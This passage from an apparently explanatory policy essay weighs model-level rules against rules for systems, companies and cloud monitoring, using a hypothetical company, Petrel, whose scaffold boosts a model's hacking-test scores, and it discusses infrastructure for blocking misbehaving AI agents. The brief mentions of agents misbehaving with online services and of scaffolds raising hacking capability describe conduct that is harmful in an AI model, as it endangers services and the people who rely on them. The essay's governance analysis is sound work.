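Only the system rule would require Petrel to measure and report what its scaffold adds, but regulators would also find that rule the hardest to apply to the right companies. Combining approaches could help. If Tern's developer required business customers to report large gains on a standard hacking test, Petrel would know of its duty from its contract, and the developer could include the result in its own regular report. This would not work for an open-weight model, which Petrel could use without asking anyone.

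### Are these rules premature?

Critics can object that the alternatives are not ready. Rules for systems have to cover a huge variety of companies, rules for companies may produce paperwork without improving safety, and cloud monitoring may turn out to be illegal or too expensive. If regulators spread their attention over all of these, none could end up working well. This is a serious problem for an office as small as the EU's AI safety unit.

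Goemans and colleagues accept that some of the obstacles may prove impossible to overcome. They argue that governments should study and prepare the alternatives now, because otherwise they will have nothing ready if model-level rules clearly fail. They don't propose replacing model-level rules or introducing every alternative at once.

Waiting can make agent infrastructure harder to introduce. In early 2025 Chan and colleagues proposed separate channels for agents to use online services, so that a service could block misbehaving agents without blocking people. Users had a reason to prefer these channels because agents struggled with ordinary websites at the time, but Chan and colleagues warned that this incentive might soon disappear as agents improved. More than a year later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still found the infrastructure for detecting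 and remedying harmful behaviour by agents less mature than other agent infrastructure.

The objection is strongest against monitoring what cloud customers do, which should be researched before any law requires it. It is weaker against requiring regular reports from large developers, since states already require several kinds of report from them. Faster security updates are useful even if scaffolds like Petrel's turn out to be rare, because people were breaking into computers long before AI could help.
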